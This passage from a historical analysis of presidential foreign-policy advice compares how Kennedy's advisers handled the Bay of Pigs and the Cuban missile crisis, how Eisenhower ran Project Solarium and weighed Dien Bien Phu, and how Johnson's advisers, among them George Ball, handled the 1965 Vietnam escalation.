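Moens found the basic principles sound but disagreed with several of the rules. The system did not produce a range of options when the advisers held similar opinions. In those cases, the custodian could improve the process by joining the debate, which George had forbidden. Moens also thought it unnecessary to keep the custodian strictly away from diplomacy and public speaking. He blamed the system's breakdown specifically on the custodian's disregard for a free flow of information and open participation among the advisers.

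The custodian was Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, whose colleagues included Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Secretary of Defense Harold Brown. Moens's book on the same cases, *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (1990), describes Brzezinski changing from a broker between the others into an advocate. George would have expected trouble from such a change, but Moens accepted that custodians could argue for a policy as long as everyone else was still heard.

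In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a custodian is speaking up for a neglected option or a favorite one, since the custodian might use the same words in a meeting either way. Speaking up for a neglected option adds to the debate, but a custodian with a favorite has a motive to shorten it. Moens's answer was that the custodian's advice should not become the rule, and that the president should insist on hearing all policy debates among the advisers. This makes the president the final safeguard, even though the custodian was supposed to spare the president from having to watch the process.

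His other suggestion, that presidents insist on a reasonable range of opinions when they appoint advisers, deals with the problem earlier. Even a fair debate is of little use if the advisers already agree. But to follow this suggestion, a president has to want opposition before knowing what the issues will be, and presidents have political reasons to appoint allies.

Moens used four cases from one administration to show that a rule isn't always necessary, which a few cases can do. But they can't show how often a custodian who joins the debate does harm. They also have no comparison group, since nobody knows what Carter would have decided about Iran with a neutral custodian.

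### Presidents who don't want a debate

The model assumes that a president will use it. Mitchell, in *Building an Effective Advisory System*, objects that the model requires presidents to adapt to a system that may not fit the way they think. In the cases Mitchell examined, presidents rarely changed a system once they had set it up, which makes the choice at the start of a term important.

*Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) surveys other research on this question. Kowert argues that "open" presidents such as Eisenhower do best with conflicting advice, while others, such as Reagan, are more comfortable with a smaller group and more consensus. But being comfortable with consensus doesn't mean a president judges well with it, and a president who dislikes disagreement may be the one who most needs to hear it. Newmann finds that most presidents start with a fairly formal process and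 come to rely on a few trusted advisers. That can fit with Mitchell's finding if the formal meetings continue while the real discussion moves elsewhere.

The leader's own experience also matters. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017) examined the balance of foreign policy experience between leaders and their advisers, and its main lesson is that advisers' experience can't replace the leader's. When two skilled advocates debate, a president who knows little about the subject can't easily tell a strong argument from a fluent one, and multiple advocacy doesn't provide that ability.

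Some researchers think governments have the opposite problem to the one George worried about. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, use "polythink" for a group whose members see a situation so differently that they fall into conflict. Other symptoms are confusion and leaks, and the group may end up unable to act. The kind of debate George wanted could make this worse if the president doesn't end it.

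Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, in *Tell It Like It Is*, studied senior officials just below cabinet level in the US government. They suggest that decisiveness, rather than vigilance, set outstanding executives apart, and that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. People may call executives outstanding partly for being decisive, which would exaggerate the difference. Officials at that level also make many decisions that they can correct later, whereas George built his model for decisions about war. A deputy secretary who debates every choice at length will get little done, but that isn't a reason to decide quickly whether to go to war.

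### What became of the custodian

American practice has moved away from George's design, in which the national security adviser would stay out of the policy argument. According to the White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024), national security advisers have become the president's most important source of policy advice on foreign affairs and national security, and they almost always play a major part in deciding how an administration will organize its policy-making.

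*The Role of the National Security Adviser* (2019), the record of a roundtable, describes two roles that have coexisted since the Kennedy administration, "honest broker" and policy adviser. Presidents clearly want both. Some advisers have balanced them well, while others have caused discord by pushing their own views so hard that a secretary of state or defense stopped trusting them.

Pfiffner suggests a more modest rule than George's. Neutral brokers may tell the president what they think if they also report everyone else's views faithfully. This rule fits Moens's evidence from the Carter years. If the broker doesn't report fairly, the president has to make sure that every serious view gets a hearing. Officials who no longer trust the broker find their own ways to reach the president. The president may then hear just as many opinions, but in separate conversations where no opponent can challenge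 them.

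## Kennedy's advisers at the Bay of Pigs and in the Cuban missile crisis

Three of the nine malfunctions on George's list seem to come from one decision, President Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961. George also counted the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 among the episodes in which multiple advocacy was useful. Kennedy and several of his chief advisers took part in both, so writers have often treated the two episodes as a natural experiment in how a president should take advice. The experiment is weak because much else changed in the 18 months between them, but the records show unusually well what each adviser knew and wanted.

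### The planners and their reviewers

In March 1960, President Eisenhower approved a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) program to undermine Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. It called for a small force of exiles to slip onto the island and train guerrillas. By November, the officials who approved covert operations thought Castro had become too strong for this to work, but they hadn't agreed on a substitute. The CIA had begun to turn the exiles into a conventional force that would land on a beach and, it hoped, set off an uprising. Richard Bissell, the agency's deputy director for plans, was chiefly responsible for the new plan.

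After the landing failed, the CIA's inspector general and his staff interviewed about 125 agency employees. In *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*, Kirkpatrick (1961) found that the director, Allen Dulles, had relied for military advice on officers assigned to the project. Those officers were building the invasion force, so Dulles lacked what Kirkpatrick called "completely objective counsel". Dulles's deputy, an Air Force general, could not provide it either, because he was helping to run the air operations.

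Other people in the agency could have given a more detached view. Its Project Review Committee never examined the plan, and the project's leaders largely ignored the three senior staffs that advised on technical questions. The chief of operations heard at least twice that the project was dangerously mismanaged, but he declined to get involved. American intelligence estimated that Castro had 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militia, against about 1,500 exiles. Kirkpatrick thought the intelligence studies of the time clearly showed the need for a calm reappraisal, but the planners were exhausted and in a hurry, and nobody made one.

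The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, provided the main outside check in February 1961. They gave a plan to land near Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast, "a fair chance of ultimate success". They also warned that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless many Cubans rose up or substantial reinforcements arrived. Their opinion of the exile troops rested on "second and third hand reports", so they asked for a team of officers to inspect the force.

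Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the officer responsible for the words "fair chance" later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy could easily have taken the phrase to mean better odds. Suppose an invasion succeeds only if four things go right, such as surprise, control of the air, a safe landing and an uprising, and each is 70% likely. If the four are independent, all go right only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A specialist on any one part could honestly say it would probably succeed, and a president who heard four such answers might well approve a plan that would probably fail.

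Three officers visited the exiles' camp in Guatemala, and the Joint Chiefs submitted their evaluation on March 10. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the declassified documents, the officers were mostly positive about the troops but thought the supply preparations inadequate. The visit gave the Chiefs firsthand information about the exiles, but they still depended on the CIA for most of what they knew about Cuba. Their February review had listed no jets among Cuba's combat aircraft, but it warned that the air strikes could fail if the CIA's estimate was wrong and Cuba had some. Cuba did have a few T-33 jet trainers, which proved very effective against the exiles' bombers. The Chiefs had identified the risk but had no separate source they could use to judge its size.

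Within days, the plan the Joint Chiefs had studied also changed. On March 11, Kennedy rejected the Trinidad landing because it would involve the United States too openly. Four days later, the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs called the new site feasible but still preferred Trinidad. They later said that they had heard the final plan only orally, so their staffs could not study it properly, and that they had regarded the operation as the CIA's responsibility. CIA officials nevertheless cited the Chiefs' approval to defend the plan.

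| What the plan needed | What its supporters expected | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| An uprising | Many insurgents would join the landing | The CIA had no intelligence that significant numbers of Cubans would join |
| Control of the air | Bombers would destroy Castro's aircraft on the ground | Cuba had jets, and the need to hide the American role limited the strikes |
| An escape route | Defeated troops could become guerrillas in the mountains | Swamp surrounded the new site, far from the mountains near Trinidad |
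| Deniability | The landing would look like a Cuban revolt | American newspapers had reported on the recruiting for over three months |

Kennedy asked about the escape route on March 29, and Bissell, the plan's main advocate, told him that the force would have to be withdrawn if the landing failed. Yet the Chiefs later said they had assumed that the troops would take to the hills, and the official inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor concluded that the same belief had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials. The belief apparently survived even after Bissell had contradicted it in front of the president. One possible reason, reported in the inquiry's second memorandum, is that senior officials had directed the operation through ad hoc meetings, without considering written plans or arranging to record their decisions (Cuba Study Group, 1961).

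### How the doubts got lost

Kennedy had asked to hear disagreements. A chronology excerpted by the A-Mark Foundation records that in early February he wrote twice to McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, to ask whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba. At a White House meeting on February 18, Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued for delay. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to a meeting on April 4, where Fulbright spoke against the invasion plan but the other advisers supported it.

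Other opponents were left out of the deliberations. Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, wrote to Rusk on March 31 that the invasion would be risky, would apparently violate international law and would damage America's standing abroad. The American Social History Project's *A U.S. Diplomat Expresses Misgivings About the Bay of Pigs Invasion* reproduces part of the memo. *Advisers on Cuba* (1961), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, cites the American columnist James Reston, who wrote that the State Department's planning staff had not been consulted and that little effort had been made to include known opponents. Adlai Stevenson, who had to defend the United States at the United Nations, heard about the operation only at the very end.

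Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, put his objections in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings. In his memoir *A Thousand Days* (1965), he reproached himself for his silence, though he doubted that speaking up would have changed the outcome. He also recalled that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had taken him aside and told him to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind.

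Kennedy's last reassurance came from Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine officer who ran the project's military side and had a large stake in the decision. On April 13, Hawkins cabled from Central America that he shared the exile leaders' confidence, which largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts, according to the State Department summary. Hawkins had earlier recommended abandoning the operation if policy did not allow adequate air support, so his confidence depended on support that Kennedy could still withdraw.

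On the evening of April 16, Kennedy took Rusk's advice and canceled the air strikes planned for the next dawn. Hawkins and the project's chief had told Bissell that evening to insist that cancellation would be disastrous. Bissell and Dulles's deputy protested to Rusk, who offered to let them telephone the president, but they declined. Kirkpatrick reports that Rusk took their refusal to mean that the strikes weren't vital. Hawkins, who best understood the danger, wasn't in the room. The two men who spoke for him were Bissell, a civilian with no military experience, and Dulles's deputy, a general who did not press the point.

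The exiles landed on April 17, ran out of ammunition and surrendered on April 19. The canceled strikes may not have been decisive. Kirkpatrick thought Castro's army might have crushed even a successful landing.

The investigators had their own interests. Three of the four members of Taylor's group, Dulles, Robert Kennedy and Admiral Burke of the Joint Chiefs, were judging a failure in which they or their relatives had played a part. Kirkpatrick judged only CIA employees. According to a CIA article on the dispute, his findings angered the few senior officers allowed to read them. Bissell's formal reply, *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18*, discussed the responsibility of the government as well as the agency. The two inquiries still agree on many points that embarrassed their own members, including the poor communication between the planners and the president.

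### Janis's explanation

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, thought the meetings themselves had gone wrong. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he used "groupthink" to mean that members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Pfiffner summarizes the conditions for it as high stakes, heavy pressure and secrecy. Members may then come to feel invulnerable and morally right, underestimate the enemy and leave their first assumptions unexamined.

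When one adviser keeps a doubt private because nobody else seems to share it, the others take the silence for agreement and keep their own doubts private too, until each believes that the group is unanimous. Members may also put pressure on dissenters or act as "mindguards", Janis's term for people who shield the group from unwelcome information. He counted Robert Kennedy as a mindguard for his warning to Schlesinger, and Rusk for not bringing his deputy's objections before the group. Janis also blamed the president for letting the CIA's representatives answer each objection as it came up instead of having the other advisers discuss it.

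Groupthink needs different remedies from the hidden profiles described in the section on tumor boards, where students overlooked facts that only one of them knew. A list of who knows what would have helped those students, but not Schlesinger, who had already written down his objections.

### Was it groupthink?

Janis thought the usual explanations, such as political calculation, the administration's newness and excessive secrecy, were incomplete. His critics think he gave them too little weight.

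One objection is that the advisers were not as close as Janis's theory requires. Kennedy had been president for less than three months, and many of his officials barely knew one another. They may have kept quiet because they were new and deferred to the CIA's expertise, which is a simpler explanation than a shared need for harmony. Laboratory studies have also given only weak support to Janis's claim that close-knit groups are especially prone to groupthink, and a domineering leader seems to do more harm than friendship among the members.

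Political scientists and historians have pointed to Kennedy's own aims to explain the decision to invade. Roderick Kramer reviewed the newer evidence in 1998 and argued that concern about political damage at home accounted for the decision better than groupthink did. The documents fit this explanation well. Kennedy didn't want to disband the exile force and be accused of wasting the last good chance to remove Castro. With that fear, he might have approved the invasion even after a much franker debate.

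In *Ships in the Night* (2009), Gleijeses concluded from declassified documents and interviews with participants that the CIA and the White House had each wrongly assumed that the other saw the operation as it did. Dulles's unpublished notes, the subject of *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* (1984), suggest that this happened partly because he expected Kennedy, in a crisis, to authorize whatever the operation needed rather than let it fail. An adviser who expects this has little reason to dwell on what will happen if the president keeps his word.

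Janis's method also shares a weakness with George's, since he started from famous disasters and looked for signs of groupthink in them. He relied heavily on memoirs by people with reputations to protect.

Groupthink seems to explain Schlesinger's silence and the warning he received, but not why the advisers believed that Cubans would rise up or that defeated troops could escape. They believed this because the planners had told them so. An open discussion might have exposed the loss of the escape route, since Bissell knew the answer and had given it when Kennedy asked. It could have corrected the estimate of the uprising only if someone present had a separate source of information.

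### October 1962

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He called together a group later known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. It was wider than the group that had discussed the Bay of Pigs landing. Besides Rusk, Bundy and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, it included the treasury secretary and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, and it heard from outsiders such as Dean Acheson.

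Robert Kennedy described the ExComm's methods in *Thirteen Days*, a memoir published in 1969, after his death. The members debated without regard to rank, he wrote, and the president stayed away from some meetings so that his presence wouldn't inhibit them. On October 19 they split into groups to draft rival plans. One group planned a naval blockade, including its legal basis and the circumstances in which force might follow. Another planned an air strike, including the targets and a message to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The groups then exchanged papers, criticized each other's work and revised their own.

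The options changed during that week. On the first day, when Kennedy and his advisers mostly discussed air strikes, he said the United States would certainly attack the missile sites. By October 20, he had chosen the blockade, which left him free to attack later. The next day he questioned General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike. Sweeney expected the attack to succeed but couldn't promise that it would destroy every known missile, and American intelligence had probably not located them all. Bissell had never volunteered such a blunt account of what his Bay of Pigs plan could not do.

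ExComm also had much better access to the evidence. A CIA record published by the National Security Archive (2022) lists briefings to the group on several consecutive days. On October 23, Arthur Lundahl, the agency's chief photo interpreter, briefed the members on the latest photographs. The next day the director reported rapid progress at the missile sites and 22 Soviet ships on their way to Cuba. The CIA also sent Lundahl to New York to help Stevenson, whom the planners of 1961 had left uninformed until the end.

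The advisers still depended on the CIA to interpret the photographs. Robert Kennedy recalled that one of the missile sites looked to him like a field cleared for a farm, so he had to take the interpreters' word for what it was. But the interpreters were not proposing a policy, and other specialists could re-examine the film. In 1961, by contrast, the planners' estimate of the coming uprising had rested mostly on their own contacts, and nobody outside the project had tested it. Their figure for Castro's active opponents grew from about 2,200 in a paper of March 11 to nearly 7,000 a month later, though Kirkpatrick suspected that the larger number included people who merely disliked Castro.

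### What the recordings changed

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997). The transcripts suggest that the procedure mattered less than the memoirs claim. Late on October 18, before the groups drafted their papers, Kennedy dictated a note that opinion had moved during the day from an air strike to a blockade. Bundy reopened the case for a strike the next morning, so the papers may have tested and improved a choice that most members were already leaning toward, but they didn't produce it.

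The president also missed some meetings because he was on campaign trips, which he could not cancel without alerting the press. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library who spent years listening to the tapes, concluded that Robert Kennedy was much more aggressive in the meetings than his memoir suggests.

The difference between the memoirs and the recordings matters most for October 27, when Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought most of the world would see this as a fair trade. Most of his advisers opposed it, mainly because they feared the effect on the NATO allies. Kennedy kept returning to the point and was the group's strongest advocate of a compromise. If the group had followed its majority, it would probably have taken a harder line.

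That evening Kennedy settled the question of a missile trade with eight or nine advisers in the Oval Office. They agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, as long as the Soviets kept the assurance secret. The rest of ExComm, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson and the director of the CIA, did not know about it. Bundy described the meeting in *Danger and Survival* in 1988. The full group had argued about a trade that afternoon, so Kennedy had heard the objections. But nobody outside the small circle could point out the risks of a secret promise, and Johnson later became president with a misleading picture of how the crisis had ended.

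The peaceful outcome doesn't prove that the process was good either. The Soviets had tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba and several times as many troops as the Americans estimated, facts that Western historians learned only decades later. An invasion, which some advisers favored, could have started a nuclear war. None of the rival papers could have revealed this, because their drafters all relied on the same incomplete intelligence. The outcome also depended on Khrushchev, who could have responded differently to the same American decision.

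The two cases also cannot show how much the procedure mattered. In 1961 the advisers received a finished plan with soldiers already in training, and rejecting it would have been visibly damaging politically. In 1962 they started with a problem and no chosen response, although the Pentagon had contingency plans. By then Kennedy had also learned to distrust confident experts. Any of these differences could have improved the second discussion, even without the subgroups.

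### When the planner is also the judge

The records support a narrower conclusion about advisers who assess a policy they planned. A president needs these advisers because they usually know the plan best. But Hawkins and Bissell had spent months on the landing, and they would probably have expressed confidence to Kennedy whether its chances were good or bad. An adviser who would endorse nearly any version of a plan, like the accommodating doctor in the section on cancer patients, provides little evidence by endorsing any one of them.

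Adding a separate reviewer is not enough to ensure a useful review. The Joint Chiefs had no part in designing the Bay of Pigs landing, but they got their facts about Cuba from its designers and saw it as someone else's operation, so they had little means of finding errors and little reason to press the ones they found. A useful review in March 1961 would have needed analysts with their own information about Cuba, a written copy of the final plan, and someone to notice that the Chiefs' main assessment applied to a different beach.

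The kind of question also matters. In April 1961 the planners asked Hawkins to evaluate the brigade's chances, and he expressed confidence in the men. In October 1962 Kennedy wanted to know whether Sweeney's aircraft would destroy all the missiles. Both officers were judging operations they had helped prepare, but the question for Sweeney was much harder to answer with general optimism.

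## Eisenhower's and Johnson's advisers on the Soviet Union and Vietnam

In the summer of 1953, President Eisenhower had three teams each develop a different strategy toward the Soviet Union and present it to him on the same day. The teams in this exercise, Project Solarium, had weeks to prepare, whereas Kennedy's advisers drafted their rival plans for Cuba hurriedly during a crisis nine years later. Project Solarium came closer than any other foreign policy episode to a designed test of rival counsel, though nobody intended it as an experiment.

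### Three teams with three briefs

The project grew out of a disagreement in the White House solarium in May 1953, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that time was working against the United States and Eisenhower disagreed. According to *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023), Eisenhower called for an exercise to examine the alternatives rather than settling the matter there. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) summarizes each team's assigned position and its report.

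| Team and chairman | Assigned policy | Team's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: George Kennan, diplomat and Soviet specialist | Keep strong forces and allies for years, and exploit Soviet weaknesses without materially raising the risk of general war | About $40 billion a year in the long run, possibly more |
| B: Major General James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and answer any military advance across it with general war | No lower than current levels, but steadier |
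| C: Vice Admiral Richard Conolly | Disrupt and weaken the Soviet bloc, accepting a greater risk of war | About $60 billion in fiscal 1954 and 1955, below $45 billion by 1958 |

The teams worked at the National War College in Washington for about six weeks. The plan attached to *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (Eisenhower, 1953) provided for briefings from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the State Department. Experts from the departments would answer the teams' questions, believing that they were helping with a college project. The teams would rehearse before a panel that could criticize their work. State Department records show that the National Security Council (NSC) agreed to give the teams the substance of a military plan so sensitive that Eisenhower wanted a list of everyone who had heard it.

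The teams had far better access to information than the Joint Chiefs had before the Bay of Pigs, but their evidence wasn't independent because they drew on the same briefings. Anything the CIA didn't know about the Soviet Union would probably be missing from all three reports. Michael Gallagher, whose research Hudson describes, concluded that the intelligence was incomplete and that the teams' own experts had to speculate.

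Eisenhower gave the teams equal time. Cutler recorded in *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President* that each team would have two hours and that the audience would hold its questions until the end, because earlier questions might take time from the later presentations. The audience on July 16 included the cabinet members responsible for foreign and defense policy and the heads of the armed services.

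Hearing the plans together let officials compare claims that would have been hard to judge alone and that they might otherwise have accepted. Team B argued that its policy would cost less in the long run than any policy that accepted small wars. Team C argued that its own would eventually cost less than A's or B's because it would end the Cold War.

The teams' one shared conclusion about money went against Eisenhower's instincts. All three thought the American economy could support a large defense effort for years, and Kennan's team recommended keeping taxes at their current level or higher. Agreement between advocates of opposing policies usually makes a point more likely to be true, but no team was assigned to argue for lower spending, and many members were military officers or diplomats. Eisenhower warned the meeting that asking free people for more than they wanted to give would require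 ever more controls, until the country became a "garrison state".

Assigning policies to the teams also limited what they could prove. The organizers told team A to assume that time could work in the West's favor, the point on which Dulles and Eisenhower had disagreed. Team C concluded from its own analysis that time had been working against the West. A team that argues from an assigned premise can show what follows from it, but its report is not evidence that the premise is true.

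Eisenhower told the teams that their similarities mattered more than their differences and asked them to combine the best features into one policy, but they refused. In his account, attached to the State Department's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Cutler explains that teams A and C in particular disagreed about what the Russians intended. They could have produced "a watered-down position" but would not really have agreed with it. Eisenhower "seemed very put out", but the refusal was useful to him because a merged plan would have hidden the disagreement, as a tumor board's single recommendation can.

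### What Solarium changed

Cutler, who came closer than any other national security adviser to George's custodian-manager, then took over. NSC staff summarized the presentations, members of each team checked the summaries, and the council's Planning Board worked on a policy. The National Security Council (1953) adopted the policy as NSC 162/2 on October 29, and the document lists a Solarium memorandum among its references. The strategy, which became known as the New Look, aimed to contain Soviet power rather than drive it back, and it relied on nuclear weapons because they cost less than large conventional forces.

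Historians disagree about which team influenced the policy most. Kennan wrote in his memoirs that the president had approved his team's concept, leaving Dulles, who had dismissed him from the State Department, saddled with his policy. William Pickett, who obtained the declassified papers in 1985, traced three of the five recommendations in a council document of July 30 to team A, one to team B and one to team C. Campbell Craig thought team B contributed most. Hudson reports all these views, and also a caution from Robert Bowie, who headed the State Department's planning staff, that the Planning Board did the drafting and that a separate study by the Joint Chiefs also contributed. If policy can plausibly be traced to any of the three teams, it is hard to show that the exercise determined it.

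Eisenhower may also have known what he wanted from the start. The historian Richard Immerman argued that Eisenhower "stacked the deck" by choosing Kennan over the more hawkish Paul Nitze and by putting Colonel Andrew Goodpaster on team C to moderate it. The organizers also dropped a possible fourth option, preventive war, early in the process. Hudson calls Immerman's evidence circumstantial. A May 18 list of proposed members already has Kennan in charge of team A and Goodpaster on team C, but it also has Nitze on Kennan's team, and it doesn't show who suggested any of them.

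Goodpaster and Bowie both later described Solarium as a way to educate senior officials. Bowie added that Eisenhower wanted them to hear the arguments and then hear him announce the decision. This is a sensible use of a debate, because officials who have heard their preferred policy lose a fair argument may carry out the winning one more willingly. One of Destler's worries about George's model was whether the losing officials would do so. But if educating officials was the main purpose, Solarium is stronger evidence that rival teams can help a president persuade his advisers than that they can change his mind.

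The sources on Solarium also have some weaknesses. Historians have found no full record of the July 16 discussion. Goodpaster, Kennan and Bowie, who did much to build Solarium's reputation, had all worked on the project or its follow-up, and some of their best-known recollections date from the 1980s. Ionut Popescu argues that the strategy failed by its own standards because defense costs kept rising. Melvyn Leffler noted that the choices left out obvious possibilities, such as trying to relax tensions with the Soviet Union. No later president is known to have repeated the exercise.

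### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

The following spring, Eisenhower had to decide whether to go to war in Vietnam. France was fighting a communist-led independence movement there, and in March 1954 the movement's forces besieged a large French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favored an American air strike. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, opposed intervention and warned that it would lead to a costly ground war. Eisenhower had already told the NSC in January that he was strongly against sending ground troops.

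On April 3, congressional leaders told Dulles and Radford that they would support intervention only if allies joined in. Britain declined, the United States never launched the strike, and the garrison surrendered on May 7.

In *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), the political scientists John Burke and Fred Greenstein compared this decision with President Johnson's in 1965. They examined whether each president's advisers had considered the alternatives systematically and rigorously, not whether the decisions were good. Both presidents heard from advisers on each side, so the comparison is mostly about how the arguments reached them.

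Eisenhower heard many of the arguments in regular NSC meetings, with papers prepared by staff, where advisers could disagree in front of him and answer one another. He also settled matters in private. A State Department record from early May describes a meeting where Eisenhower, Dulles and Cutler discussed the conditions for intervention, which included an invitation from the local people and some form of collective action. They reached no real decision about a proposed cease-fire. The formal debates therefore didn't cover everything that mattered, but they gave Eisenhower a way to test what he heard in private.

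### The troop decisions of 1965

Johnson relied much more than Eisenhower on small, informal meetings and private memos. By early 1965, about 23,000 American military advisers were in South Vietnam, whose government was losing to a communist insurgency backed by North Vietnam. Johnson approved sustained bombing of the North in February and sent Marines to guard an air base in March. General Maxwell Taylor, then ambassador in Saigon, had objected that once the first combat troops arrived, it would be hard to limit further deployments. In April, Johnson allowed the Marines to go on the offensive.

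Fredrik Logevall's *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* reports that 47,000 American troops were in Vietnam by mid-May, on the way to a ceiling of 82,000. In late July, after several days of meetings, Johnson approved another 50,000 at once and privately agreed to a further 50,000 by the end of the year. Unlike many writers, Logevall doesn't treat July as the moment of decision, because by then the air campaign was months old and large numbers of troops were already there.

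| | Eisenhower, 1954 | Johnson, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading supporter of force | Admiral Radford | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara |
| Leading opponent | General Ridgway | George Ball, undersecretary of state |
| Main setting | NSC meetings with staff papers, plus private talks | Small informal meetings and memos |
| American position | Paying much of the cost of a French war | Already bombing, with troops under fire |
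| Neglected question | How much would losing Indochina matter? | How many troops would be enough, and how could the United States leave? |

Johnson's officials wrote plenty of analysis in 1964 and 1965, some of it deeply pessimistic. In June 1964, when Johnson asked whether the loss of South Vietnam and Laos would bring down the rest of the region, CIA analysts replied that Cambodia was the only country likely to fall quickly. But Burke and Greenstein found that officials never debated much of this work against opposing views in front of the president. A president can receive a warning of a long war and a request for more battalions without anyone having to reconcile them. In 1954 the two sides did argue in front of Eisenhower, despite the weak analysis that George criticized.

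Advisers also had reason to keep quiet about their doubts, since even a private objection could get them excluded. In February 1965, Vice President Hubert Humphrey wrote to Johnson that the previous autumn's election victory made 1965 the best year to accept the political risk of withdrawing from Vietnam. Johnson was angry and kept him out of discussions of the war for many months.

### Process, beliefs and politics

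The two presidents also faced different political circumstances. Eisenhower was a celebrated general who had just ended the Korean War, and few people would have called him weak for staying out of the French war in Vietnam. Johnson had inherited a commitment to the South Vietnamese government, which Eisenhower had chosen to support after 1954. When Johnson announced the troop increase on July 28, 1965, he named three presidents who had made the commitment over 11 years.

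Johnson had a large domestic program before Congress. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, Francis Bator, who had worked on Johnson's NSC staff, argues that this program is the key to Johnson's decisions in Vietnam. On this account, Johnson feared that either a defeat or an open debate about a large war would wreck his legislation, so he escalated quietly. If so, a fuller debate among his advisers would have threatened his plan, and redesigning the NSC would not have removed his reason to avoid that debate.

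Eisenhower's later advice suggests that circumstances mattered a great deal. When Johnson consulted him in February 1965, he argued for holding South Vietnam and accepted that this might take several divisions. He had kept the United States out of the war in 1954, after a process that Burke and Greenstein admired, but he favored fighting once American prestige was at stake. He gave that advice without a staff or a debate, so it doesn't show what he would have decided in Johnson's place.

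How much credit the 1954 process deserves also depends on what Eisenhower wanted. Some historians think he set conditions he expected Congress and the British to reject. If so, the debate mainly helped him carry out a decision he had reached early. Others think he was seriously prepared to intervene, in which case the British refusal may have mattered more than anything said in the NSC. Greenstein was also a leader of the scholarly movement that restored Eisenhower's reputation, as Hudson describes, so readers might want to check his account of Eisenhower against another historian's.

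On this evidence, a better-organized debate might not have kept Johnson out of the war, but it would probably have made him confront, early in 1965, how many troops the policy would need and what he would do if they weren't enough.

### George Ball

Ball had experience relevant to Vietnam that most of his colleagues lacked. As a lawyer, he had worked for the French government during its war there, and during the Second World War he had helped direct a study of what bombing had achieved in Germany. In 1961 he warned Kennedy that sending troops would put 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, and about 385,000 American troops were there by the end of 1966. When Ball gave the warning, Kennedy called him "crazier than Hell", according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007), and Ball took his dissent little further while Kennedy was president. The opponents of intervention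 never had enough support to form a faction, as The New York Review of Books noted.

Under Johnson, Ball tried again. In October 1964 he wrote a long memo questioning the assumptions behind the policy and gave it to Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, who had kept their posts. It reached Johnson only in late February 1965, after he had approved the sustained bombing. Johnson read it and discussed it with his advisers. Ball sent several more memos, and on July 1 he proposed that the United States cut its losses and seek a compromise.

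James Thomson had been an assistant to Chester Bowles, whose objections to the Bay of Pigs landing had gone nowhere, and later spent two years on the NSC staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America's *Best Magazine Interpretation of Foreign Affairs* (1968). In *How Could Vietnam Happen*, the article that won the award, Thomson (1968) explained how the government "domesticated" its dissenters. Dissenters wanted to keep their place, and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so Ball's colleagues welcomed his doubts and encouraged him to act as the house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak from time to time, he felt that he had done his duty, they felt that they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. Thomson counted himself among these dissenters, recalling his pride when his White House superior called him his "favorite dove".

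He also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials hold back an objection today to keep their influence for a more important question later. Each silence can be reasonable, but an official who always waits for a better moment never objects. Much the same small group had run the policy since 1961, Thomson noted, so a doubter had to persuade people to admit their own mistake.

The opposing view is that Johnson heard Ball's case and rejected it. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, whose 1979 book on the war was subtitled *The System Worked*, argued that presidents received realistic, often gloomy advice and knew that victory was unlikely, but escalated because they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. Betts drew on the book in *Misadventure Revisited* (1983). Johnson's treatment of Ball fits this reading fairly well. At a White House meeting on July 21, 1965, he asked whether anyone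 opposed McNamara's proposal, gave Ball time that afternoon to make his case, and questioned him on whether withdrawal would destroy America's credibility. Ball replied that failing to defeat guerrillas would damage it more.

Ball disliked the idea that he had been playing a role. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson called him a "devil's advocate" so that outsiders who heard of Ball's opposition would not take it for a split in the government.

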